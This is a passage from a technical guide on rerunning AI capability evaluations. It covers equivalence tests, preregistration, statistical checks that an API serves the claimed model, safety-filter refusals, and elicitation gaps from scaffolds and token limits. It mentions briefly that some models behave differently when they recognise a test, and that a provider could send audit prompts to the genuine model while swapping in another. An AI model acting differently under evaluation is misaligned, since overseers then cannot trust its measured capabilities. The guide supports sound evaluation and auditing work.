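| Gap of at most 10 points | 23.3 points: fails | 1.7 points: passes |
| Inside the original's 95% Wilson interval | 35% is outside 46–70%: fails | 15% is inside 9–28%: passes |
| Test for a difference | 2.6 standard errors: differs | 0.25 standard errors: no difference found |
| En | 1.3: fails | 0.13: passes |
| Equivalence test at 10 points | 90% interval from 9 to 38: fails | 90% interval from −9 to 13: fails |
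| **Verdict** | **Discrepancy** | **Inconclusive** |

Model A passes everything except the equivalence test. The two scores are 1.7 points apart, but the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 13 points, which is more than the tolerance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a match at this success rate, the institutes would need about 230 runs on each side, nearly four times as many as they ran.

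Model B's result is a discrepancy, although the true gap could be slightly under 10 points. The result would be inconclusive under the stricter definition, which requires the whole interval to lie outside the tolerance.

The 60 runs are ten runs on each of six scenarios, so treating them as 60 independent draws overstates the noise. Separating out the scenario that Model B always completed reduces the standard error from 8.9 to 7.7 points. The gap stays at 23.3 points, which is about 3.0 standard errors.

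### How many trials a match takes

A match requires |*d*| + 1.645*u* to be less than Δ. If there is no true difference, 80% of gaps fall within 1.282*u* of zero, so the outsider has an 80% chance of confirming the match when Δ = 2.927*u*. With *n* trials on each side and a success rate of *p*, *u*² is 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.927² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ²

For a 50% success rate on every item and a tolerance of 10 points, *n* is about 430 trials each for the original and the rerun, or 22 trials per item on a 20-item test.

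The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. If the pipelines differ slightly, the interval has less room to fit within the tolerance. The second and third rows of the table below assume true differences of 3 and 5 points.

| Tolerance | True difference | Trials on each side | Trials per item, 20 coin-flip items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 430 | 22 |
| 10 points | 3 points | 630 | 32 |
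| 10 points | 5 points | 1,240 | 62 |
| 20 points | 0 | 110 | 6 |
| 5 points | 0 | 1,710 | 86 |
| 2 points | 0 | 10,700 | 536 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of trials. The last row shows what borrowing a 2-point limit from hardware testing would cost.

Singh's planning formula uses 0.84 where this one uses 1.28, and gives 310 trials instead of 430. The value 0.84 is correct if only one end of the interval is likely to cross the tolerance, for example when the true difference is 5 points. When the true difference is zero, either end can cross it, and 310 trials give only a 60% chance of confirming a match. Singh's required trial counts assume a true difference of zero, so they need to be about 39% larger to give the intended 80% chance.

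A rerun needs fewer trials when the model's results are more consistent. In a rerun on identical items, the mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over the items replaces *p*(1 − *p*). If the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 4 of the 20 items and always or never solves the other 16, five trials per item are enough.

The developer may have run too few trials for any rerun to match. If the developer ran one trial on each of 20 items that the model passes half the time, uncertainty in the developer's score alone extends the 90% interval by 18 points on either side. The outsider can't bring that within a 10-point tolerance by running more trials. If the developer ran 15 trials per item, the outsider needs 38 per item for an 80% chance of a match. If the developer ran ten, the outsider can't reach an 80% chance even with unlimited trials. The outsider should do this calculation before starting and, if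 necessary, ask the developer for more trials.

These formulas use a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when scores are near zero. With the Beta method, two scores of 0 out of 20 give a 90% interval for the difference of about −10.1 to +10.1 points, so even these identical scores narrowly fail to match at a tolerance of 10 points.

### Setting the tolerance from the decision

The tolerance should be the largest gap that wouldn't change what the regulator does. When there is a risk threshold, the starting point is

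Δ = distance from the developer's score to the threshold − safety margin

If the developer reports 30%, the threshold is 50%, and the regulator wants a 10-point safety margin, the tolerance is 10 points. The margin has to cover both the noise in the developer's score and the chance that the test understates the danger.

With a reported score of 45%, the distance to the threshold is only 5 points even before subtracting a safety margin, and showing a match would take more than 1,700 trials on each side. Comparing the two runs is a poor use of money in that case. The outsider could instead test directly whether the model's success rate is below the threshold, pooling both sides' trials if nothing suggests that the pipelines differ. If the answer is still unclear, the regulator can treat the model as over the threshold.

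Higher and lower rerun scores may need different tolerances. When the developer reports a dangerous-capability score below the threshold, a higher rerun score could change the decision directly, while a lower one mainly raises the question of whether the outside evaluator elicited the model's full ability. A tolerance of 10 points upwards and 20 downwards would reflect this difference. If only higher scores matter, a one-sided test needs about 310 trials in each run instead of 430.

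Commercial benchmarks rarely have a threshold, but customers use them to compare models, so the usual gap between neighbouring models is a sensible upper limit for the tolerance. *NOLLI* reused the 10-point tolerance it had already applied when sorting puzzles by difficulty. A tolerance chosen for any reason of this kind is better than an arbitrary round number.

The outsider should use noise to decide how many trials to run, not how wide to make the tolerance, because otherwise a badly designed test would get a wider one. But a tolerance can be too narrow for known differences in set-up. If the variance budget allows 3 points for memory limits and broken items, a 2-point tolerance would fail honest reruns, so the outsider should fix the set-up before paying for trials. If the outsider can't afford enough trials to confirm a match within the tolerance, they can say so in advance and expect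 an inconclusive result. Widening the tolerance to suit the money available would hide the shortage of trials.

### Registering the plan

An outsider who has seen both scores can nearly always find a defensible rule that gives the verdict they prefer. In the Singapore-Korea table, Model A's result counts as a match under four rules but is inconclusive under the equivalence test. Registering a dated plan before the rerun prevents this because others can later check which rule was chosen.

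*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for this. In the first three phases, the evaluators define the purpose and the criteria for success, including how much uncertainty is acceptable, then choose the tests and specify the analysis. They submit this plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the main data. The last three phases cover data collection, analysis and the final report, which must explain every departure from the plan. The registration can stay private or go to a trusted third party, which matters when the plan would reveal details of a test for weapons capabilities.

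A time stamp on the plan doesn't prove that the outsider wrote it before running the test. Carro and colleagues address this by having reviewers comment on the plan and perhaps require small changes, so that data collected earlier would no longer fit it. The International Network describes preregistration as best practice and goes further, with evaluators drafting the report of results before they start setting up the model for testing. For a rerun, the draft could contain the wording of all three verdicts, with blanks for the numbers.

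The plan should record the rule, the tolerance and the reason for it, the items, the number of trials, and how to treat crashed or unfinished runs. It should also specify the grader and how it extracts answers. When Singh changed only the filter that extracts final answers from a model's output on a mathematics test, the score for the same output rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The number of trials should be set in advance because an outsider who checks the interval after every batch, and stops as soon as it fits within the tolerance, will declare too many matches. Pilot trials can inform the plan but shouldn't count towards the result.

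Plans can change if the report discloses the changes. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* separates 28 comparisons that its researchers fixed in writing before the main test from 12 exploratory ones. Some of the 28 were fixed in an amendment a day after the original plan. Evaluators also need to keep the tolerance fixed after a near miss. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a 5-point tolerance to compare a cheaper set-up with stronger models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the data supported equivalence only at 7 points, so the paper reports "near-parity" instead of a match. Publishing the smallest tolerance that would have passed, as this paper does, lets readers judge the result by their own needs.

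### Several tests at once

A rerun often includes several tests, and each can produce a false discrepancy. With ten independent tests and a 5% error rate on each, the chance of at least one false discrepancy is about 40%. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%. The outsider ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

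In the Singapore-Korea figures, such choices can change the verdict on Model B. Its p-value is 0.0084 when all runs count as independent. With six pairs of scores, Holm's limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0083, so the result just misses the limit and the verdict changes from a discrepancy to inconclusive. If the evaluators separate out the scenario that Model B always completed, the p-value falls to about 0.002 and the discrepancy returns. Both choices are defensible, but only if the evaluators make them before seeing the scores.

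Holm's correction also makes real discrepancies harder to find, which is a serious drawback for dangerous-capability tests. One compromise is to register one or two primary tests, such as those closest to a risk threshold, judge them without the correction, and apply Holm's method to the rest. If a result among the rest looks suspicious but is not significant after the correction, the outsider can repeat that test with fresh trials.

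If the outsider declares an overall match only when every test passes its own equivalence test, the risk of a false overall match stays at or below 5% without any correction for multiple tests. But honest reruns will often fail to meet this standard. With ten independent tests, each with an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is only 11%. Raising that to 80% requires a 98% chance on each test. At a 50% success rate and a 10-point tolerance, each test then needs about 770 trials per side instead of 430.

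## Checking whether the rerun tested the same model

When a rerun's lower score counts as a discrepancy under the registered rule, the first thing to check is whether both sides tested the same model. A model's name usually refers to a service, and the provider can change what that service runs. If the models differ, the gap in scores is weak evidence about either side's honesty or skill.

### What can change under one name

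| Change | Cheapest check |
|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) | Ask both sides for the exact version and date |
| Later training | Ask for a log of updates since the original test |
| Compression of the weights | Ask for the number format |
| Less computing per answer | Compare the tokens used per trial |
| Different system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first) | Ask for the full text |
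| Added safety filters | Count refusals in the transcripts |

Outsiders who test a model before its release often get an earlier checkpoint. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the UK institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic compared outsiders' findings with its own for the snapshots and the final version. A developer may also release a version that uses less compute than the one it benchmarked, as OpenAI did with o3.

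A model can change later even when its name includes a fixed version number. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may alter a model to block new jailbreaks or change the software and hardware that run it, and outsiders rarely monitor this. Bugs can also change a model's behavior. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped a model from choosing its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. The model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

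### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Statistical tests can check what the developer says about the model by comparing answers from the endpoint (the address through which a provider offers a model) with those from a trusted copy. A good test has high power, meaning it flags most changed models, and raises few false alarms when the model is unchanged.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between two sets of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the trusted copy, several times each, and counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token or character. The distance is

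average similarity within the copy's answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the models are the same, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To see how large the distance can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes the distance each time.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected extra training more than half the time after only 42 steps. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

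The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but 100 from the trusted copy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) score each answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens. They then rank the endpoint's score among the copy's 100 scores. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. They check this with a standard test (Cramér–von Mises).

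Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and varied the share of answers that came from an altered model. Averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, the test's power was 39% to 64% for 4-bit compression, 5% to 13% for 8-bit compression, and 86% to 90% for a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. When they ran an unaltered model on another type of GPU, the test flagged it 6% to 9% of the time.

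Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a third test in October 2026. It looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, and has three steps:

1. The tester runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and computes *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*)/√Σ*σ*². Here *s* is how surprising a token is to the model (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of that surprise.
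2. The tester finds the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This absorbs shifts that affect every answer, such as an unknown temperature setting.
3. The tester counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many. The limit comes from simulated audits of the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. It is the largest count needed to keep false alarms at 5% under every setting.

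With 200 answers per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the chance of detecting the substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 comparisons, with a median of 99%. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. On long answers, the chance of detecting it was 69% when its answers came from one provider and zero when they came from another.

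These figures are for mixtures of up to 25%, because Mei and colleagues designed the test to catch providers who secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. In a rerun, the more likely problem is that every answer comes from a slightly different version of the model. The weak results against a previous release suggest that API-TAIL could miss a change of checkpoint.

### Honest settings that look like substitution

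All three tests compare text, and a provider can change the text without changing the weights. Temperature, limits on unlikely words, penalties for repetition and default system prompts all affect it. Zhu and colleagues found that one host dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. The distance test flagged that endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after they restored the space.

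An audit can flag even a developer's own service. Mei and colleagues found that the developer of one model penalized repeated words on its endpoint. API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of audits when they left such penalties out of the settings they counted as legitimate, and in 3.5% when they included them.

Accepting more settings as legitimate makes real changes harder to find. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the distance and rank tests on the same broad range of settings, neither test caught any of the 10% mixtures on short answers. The distance test may have failed partly because it had only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with ten answers also failed, even for 25% mixtures.

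A rerun should accept a narrower range of settings than a general audit of providers, because the outsider can ask which settings the original used. When an endpoint added its own system prompt, API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. A customer might not care about the added prompt, but an outsider comparing scores would, because it could change them.

### Mixed and compressed models

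Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to evade such checks. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its compressed 8-bit version, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. On a smaller Llama model, the distance test detected the compressed version less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, it flagged the mixture about as often as it flagged an endpoint serving only the original model.

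Cai and colleagues found that 8-bit compression usually had little effect on scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad exam, and its compressed version scored 77.8%. The largest drop was about 5 points, for a small model on mathematics problems. Undetected compression could therefore explain a gap of a few points between the original and the rerun, but probably not one of 20. Scores on long agentic tasks might drop more, but Cai and colleagues didn't test those.

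### What a flag or a pass leaves open

A flag shows that the text differs, but the difference may not affect the score. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between the texts and the gap in accuracy (*R*² = 0.39). To check whether the difference affected the score, the outsider can get the right version of the model and repeat some of the items that the rerun failed.

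Passing an identity check covers only the prompts and dates the outsider tested. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognize well-known audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Mixing the identity prompts into the evaluation, on the same days and from the same account, makes that substitution harder.

In agentic tests, the model can also change in the middle of a task. The new model then reads the old one's text and may imitate it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a distance test against fresh samples wrongly flagged 55% to 100% of conversations in which the model had not changed. A rank test that gave the reference model the same conversation history caught 81% of switches between closed models, with 5.6% false alarms. The rank test's reference answers came from the developers' official services, so it can check a rerun through a reseller but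 can't show whether the official service has changed since the original evaluation.

### What the developer of a closed model could supply

An outsider testing a closed model has no copy of the weights and so can't use the rank test or API-TAIL. The distance test needs only samples, and Gao and colleagues suggest using an endpoint's earlier answers as the reference. A developer could therefore save ten answers to each of 25 agreed prompts on the day of the original evaluation, which is only 250 short texts, along with the sampling settings. Depositing these with a third party would stop the developer from replacing them after a dispute begins.

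A developer that ran ten trials per item may already have suitable data. Every trial of an item starts from the same prompt, so the model's first reply in each trial is a separate sample. If the rerun uses the same scaffold and settings, the outsider can compare the rerun's first replies with the original ones. This checks the model behind the published score, whereas answers to separate prompts could come from another version. Gao and colleagues measured statistical power mostly on short continuations of Wikipedia text, so it would be wise to try the method first on two runs known to use the same model.

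When asked for a random number, models give some numbers more often than others. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these one-token answers to identify models. A developer could supply a table of how often its model gave each answer, for comparison with the rerun.

Token probabilities are more sensitive to changes in a model than its text is. Tracking them can reveal a single step of extra training, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They also vary slightly with hardware, so the developer should record them several times on each agreed prompt. Many services don't show them, so a regulator may have to request them. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic's returned none (Cai and colleagues).

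Access to the weights, which the European Commission can demand, allows a stronger check. The outsider feeds the developer's saved transcripts through the weights and checks whether the model would have chosen the same tokens. If the developer also shares its random sampling seeds, more than 98% of tokens should match exactly. In tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues needed 300 tokens to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. Without the seeds, the outsider can measure how probable the tokens are under the weights, but this takes roughly five to ten times as much text.

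A developer that won't share weights could run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that certifies which code and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total speed by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The certified weights must still match those in the original test, so the developer would need to have recorded a digital fingerprint of the weights at the time.

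### Refusals counted as failures

Safety filters can make a capable model look incapable on the subjects that worry regulators. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If a filter blocks a request, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA-Diamond in two ways. The score was 93.2% when Opus answered the questions that the filters blocked, and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. The two scores differ only by the blocked questions that Opus answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

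Replacement answers can also produce a false match. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%, but that Fable 5's filters block the tasks. An outsider who reran the test on Fable 5 with replacement answers switched on could get a score close to Mythos 5's while actually measuring Opus 4.8.

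Filters change over time, too. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and released it again with a new cybersecurity filter, the model scored 54.8% on the coding test APEX-SWE, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor, which runs the test, attributes the drop mainly to the filter, which also catches harmless debugging requests.

The outsider therefore needs to label every trial as solved, failed, refused, answered partly or wholly by another model, or crashed. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains where to look in Anthropic's records. A refusal arrives as an ordinary response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so a scaffold that checks only for errors may pass it to the grader as a wrong answer. Another field can show whether a filter blocked the request and on which topic. Once Opus has taken over a conversation, later replies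 may have no visible marker, but the usage record still shows which model wrote them.

Other developers may provide less detail, and a model can also decline in plain words without any marker. The outsider then has to read the failed transcripts, or have a second model sort them and check a sample by hand. Timing can also give a clue. LatchBio, a biology software company, noticed that most refusals on its biosecurity tests of Fable 5.1 came almost at once, which suggests that a filter had blocked the prompt before the model began to answer. The refusal rate also differed between scaffolds. On one biology test, it was 49.3% in one scaffold and 16.8% in another.

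Dropping the refused items and recalculating the percentage can mislead, because filters don't block items at random. Suppose the developer's model solved 20 of 40 items. In the rerun, a filter blocks 12 items and the model solves 14 of the other 28. The rerun's score is 35% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the outsider leaves them out. The second figure equals the developer's, but whether the results really agree depends on which items the original run solved:

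| | Original, 28 unblocked items | Rerun, same 28 items | Original, 12 blocked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 14 solved | 14 solved | 6 solved |
| Case 2 | 20 solved | 14 solved | 0 solved |

The refusals account for the whole gap in case 1 but none of it in case 2, because there the original run also failed every blocked item. In case 2, the rerun failed six unblocked items that the original run passed. If it passed none that the original run failed, McNemar's mid-p value is 0.016. Comparing the runs on the same unblocked items avoids the mistake but leaves the blocked items untested, so the model's score without the filter could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

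Whether to test with filters depends on the question. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without added filters, because that is how someone with bad intentions would use each kind. An outsider checking a developer's figure should test the same version the developer did. If that version had no filters, the outsider should ask for the same access and rerun the blocked items. Any remaining gap on items that were not blocked needs another explanation, such as weaker prompts and tools in the rerun.

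## Checking whether the rerun drew out less of the model's ability

If an outsider tested the same model as the developer and got a lower score, weaker elicitation is the most likely reason. The developer knows which prompts and tools suit its model, has often adjusted its scaffold over many internal runs, and can use more computing per trial. An outsider may have only a few weeks and a general-purpose scaffold. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, publishes some simple agents for evaluators and expects developers to have much better ones.

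### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how far the model gets and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs some models in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted scaffold uses the developer's own features for long conversations. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

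OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted scaffold in November 2026, the figure on ARC Prize's *Results* page. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's score of 70.3% for the same model in the standard scaffold. ARC Prize gave more detail about the previous version in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
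| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. An outsider rerunning the test with the same model in the standard scaffold would have got a score at least 37 points lower. The standard scaffold made the model repeat reasoning it had already done and cost more at every effort level, so more computing wouldn't have closed the gap.

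OpenAI had diagnosed this problem in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, officially scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults that OpenAI found by reading the transcripts. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% in the official scaffold. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

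ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason for ranking models, but an outsider checking a developer's figure needs the developer's settings. ARC Prize now publishes scores both with and without provider-specific settings.

### The UK protocol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a checklist for experiments that try to raise a model's score. It summarized the checklist in July 2025 in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, and the International Network later added sizes for the sets of items. In working order, the main steps are:

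1. Choose a baseline set-up against which to measure every improvement, and decide how to analyse the results.
2. Run a small pilot. The Network suggests two to five exploratory items for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers.
3. Divide the other items into a tuning set, with 70% to 80% of the total, and an evaluation set, with 20% to 30%. No item may appear in more than one set.
4. Use the tuning set to repair glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try out prompts, including ones that ask it to reason step by step.
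5. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that didn't help.
6. Fix the set-up and run the evaluation set, which nobody should have looked at during tuning.

The split works badly on a short test. With 40 items, it might leave three for exploration, 28 for tuning and nine for the final comparison. If both sides run ten trials per item and the model has a 50% chance of passing each trial, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 15 points on nine items, compared with 7 on all 40. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb.

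A better plan is to tune the rerun on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep all the developer's items for the final comparison. METR suggests the public part of its own task collection as a starting point for development. A prompt that works on public tasks may not suit the developer's items, so the tuning tasks should resemble those items in length, tools and subject.

Outsiders also need a rule for failures that turn up during the final run. METR sorts them by how easy they are to fix:

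| Type of failure | Example | What to do in the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix would work on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it, after trying to fix such failures on development tasks |
| Trade-off: a fix helps some tasks and harms others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it after trying to fix such failures on development tasks |

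METR called these guidelines informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into such groups. METR wrote them to estimate the most a model could do, so they allow evaluators to repeat a spuriously failed run or count it as a success. That would bias a comparison with the developer's score. If a harmless warning appears in every trial and the outsider repeats only the failures, once each, an item's measured success rate would rise from 50% to about 75%. The outsider should repeat every trial the fault affected, including the successes.

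### Broken tools and environments

The easiest diagnostic check is to read transcripts of the rerun's failed attempts alongside the developer's transcripts for the same items. AISI notes in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help. This check comes before any work on token budgets because a model may spend most of its tokens working around a broken tool.

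In the International Network's joint exercise, the agents called tools by the wrong names, had trouble navigating file paths and tried to run Python scripts as shell commands. The scaffold also cut off long outputs, which affected 7.4% of Model E's Python results and 1.7% of Model F's (Seah and colleagues). Such errors explain a gap between the rerun's score and the original only if they are rarer in the developer's transcripts and fixing them raises the score. Many of the affected trials might have failed even without them.

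A rerun can draw out less of a model's ability because of how it connects to the model. Developers often offer both their own interface and a common format that works with many models, and the common format may drop the model's earlier reasoning. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between the two on τ-bench, while OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% from its newer interface on SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI). The outsider can check a few raw requests to see whether the scaffold sends back everything the developer recommends.

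METR expects success rates to fall smoothly as tasks get harder, so frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Very uneven results on repeated trials of one task can come from crashes or ambiguous instructions. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so evaluators should report any remarks in the transcripts that suggest the model recognized one.

### Runs cut off by a limit

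Next, the outsider calculates what share of failed trials ended at a limit on tokens, turns, time or cost. A high share is a reason to raise the limit, but it doesn't prove that the limit lowered the score. In the joint exercise, 81% of Model E's failed Cybench trials had hit the limit, but doubling it barely helped. Seah and colleagues concluded that the model was using its tokens unproductively.

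Doubling the token limit once is a weak test, though, and raising it tenfold gives a clearer answer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the limit raised success rates by roughly the same number of points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, or two items out of 40, which a small rerun could easily miss.

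Seah and colleagues provide better evidence for Model E than the doubling does. They calculated its success rate at token limits from 10,000 to 5 million, and the gains had tailed off before 1 million. More tokens in that set-up probably wouldn't have helped, but a different set-up might have.

Even when few trials are cut off, the outsider's set-up may still have drawn out less of the model's ability. Model F hit the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench trials because it usually used a tool to give up long before that. METR counts giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, since a different prompt or a little training may fix it. The outsider could easily test whether the tool is lowering the score by removing it on a few development tasks.

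### Score against token budget

The method Seah and colleagues used works on any transcripts that record token use. To get the score at any lower token limit without running new trials, the tester counts a trial as solved only if it succeeded within that limit. This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a lower limit, which may be wrong if the scaffold tells the model how many tokens remain.

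If the curve is still rising at the actual limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. Comparing the outsider's curve with the developer's can then separate the effect of the limit from other causes. In this invented example, the developer allowed 50 million tokens and the outsider 10 million:

| Token limit | Developer | Outsider, case A | Outsider, case B |
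|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 million | 34% | 33% | 16% |
| 10 million | 40% | 39% | 18% |
| 50 million | 54% | – | – |

In case A, the outsider reports 39% and the developer 54%, but their curves agree up to the outsider's token limit, so the limit explains nearly all of the gap. In case B, the outsider is already 22 points behind at 10 million tokens, so something else must be wrong, such as the prompts or tools. This comparison only works if both sides count tokens the same way, because some testers count only the model's output while others also count everything it reads.

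The token limit can have a large effect on scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per trial. Scores on the mathematics, hacking and command-line tests kept rising well beyond the limits that published evaluations typically use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could complete a simulated network attack called The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, scores levelled off within the usual limit.

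Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so an outsider still using last year's token limit may be cutting off useful work. On AISI's private hacking tasks, a trial with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, ten trials on each of 40 items would cost about $4,000.

More tokens help only if the scaffold lets the model use them. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction so that a trial could continue after the conversation no longer fit in the model's context window. They also let the model submit answers repeatedly, and in one version of the experiment they told it whether each answer was right. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark where they studied it, but it changes the test from one that accepts a single answer, so the outsider should use it only if the developer did.

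The score can also depend on how a tester divides tokens among trials. A model can work longer on a task in one trial of 50 million tokens than in each of ten trials of 5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that several shorter attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model changes files or programs as it goes. An outsider could therefore use as many tokens in total as the developer did and still get a lower score.

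AISI and Irregular, a security company that worked with it, suggest choosing a token limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all trials divided by the number of successes. This cost should fall at first as the limit rises, then climb once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success suits a tester who wants to know what an attack would cost, but it is too low for measuring the most a model can do, because models solve some hard tasks only at higher limits. To measure that maximum, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped changing.

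### Swapping scaffolds

If the curves differ even with equal budgets, each party can run the other's scaffold on the same items. This adds two results to the two in dispute. Suppose they come out like this:

| Who runs the test | Developer's scaffold | Outsider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | 31% |
| Outsider | 48% | 30% |

The score depends on the scaffold and hardly at all on who runs it, so the outsider's scaffold accounts for nearly the whole gap. If the developer had instead scored 49% with the outsider's scaffold, and the outsider had scored 32% with the developer's, the cause would be something other than the scaffold, such as the machines, the account settings or the model itself. Scores halfway between would suggest more than one cause. Each of the four results has its own noise, so each needs about as many trials as in the original comparison.

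A developer may refuse to share its scaffold for commercial reasons, but it can still run the outsider's scaffold, particularly if the outsider built it with public software. OpenAI made a one-way swap in its work on ARC-AGI-3, putting its own method of managing conversations into someone else's test.

To find which part of a scaffold caused a difference in scores, the outsider changes one part at a time, starting with memory and tools, because swapping whole scaffolds doesn't isolate the cause. But some parts work best together. OpenAI's headline gain on the public games came from combining two settings, and testing each alone might have understated the effect of both.

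### Tuning until the scores agree

One objection is that an outsider who keeps adjusting the rerun until it agrees with the original has confirmed nothing, because chance alone can produce the agreement. Suppose the developer reported 60% on a 40-item test, but in the outsider's set-up the model has a 50% chance of getting each item right. A single run, with one trial per item, has a 13% chance of scoring at least 60%. If the outsider tries ten prompts that don't change those odds, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is 76%.

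Testing on held-out items removes this advantage. When the outsider runs the winning prompt once on 40 new items of the same difficulty, the chance of reaching 60% drops back to 13%. If the improvement was real, most of it should carry over to the new items. METR treats a development score well above the final score as a possible sign of overfitting, where the tester has fitted the set-up to particular tasks.

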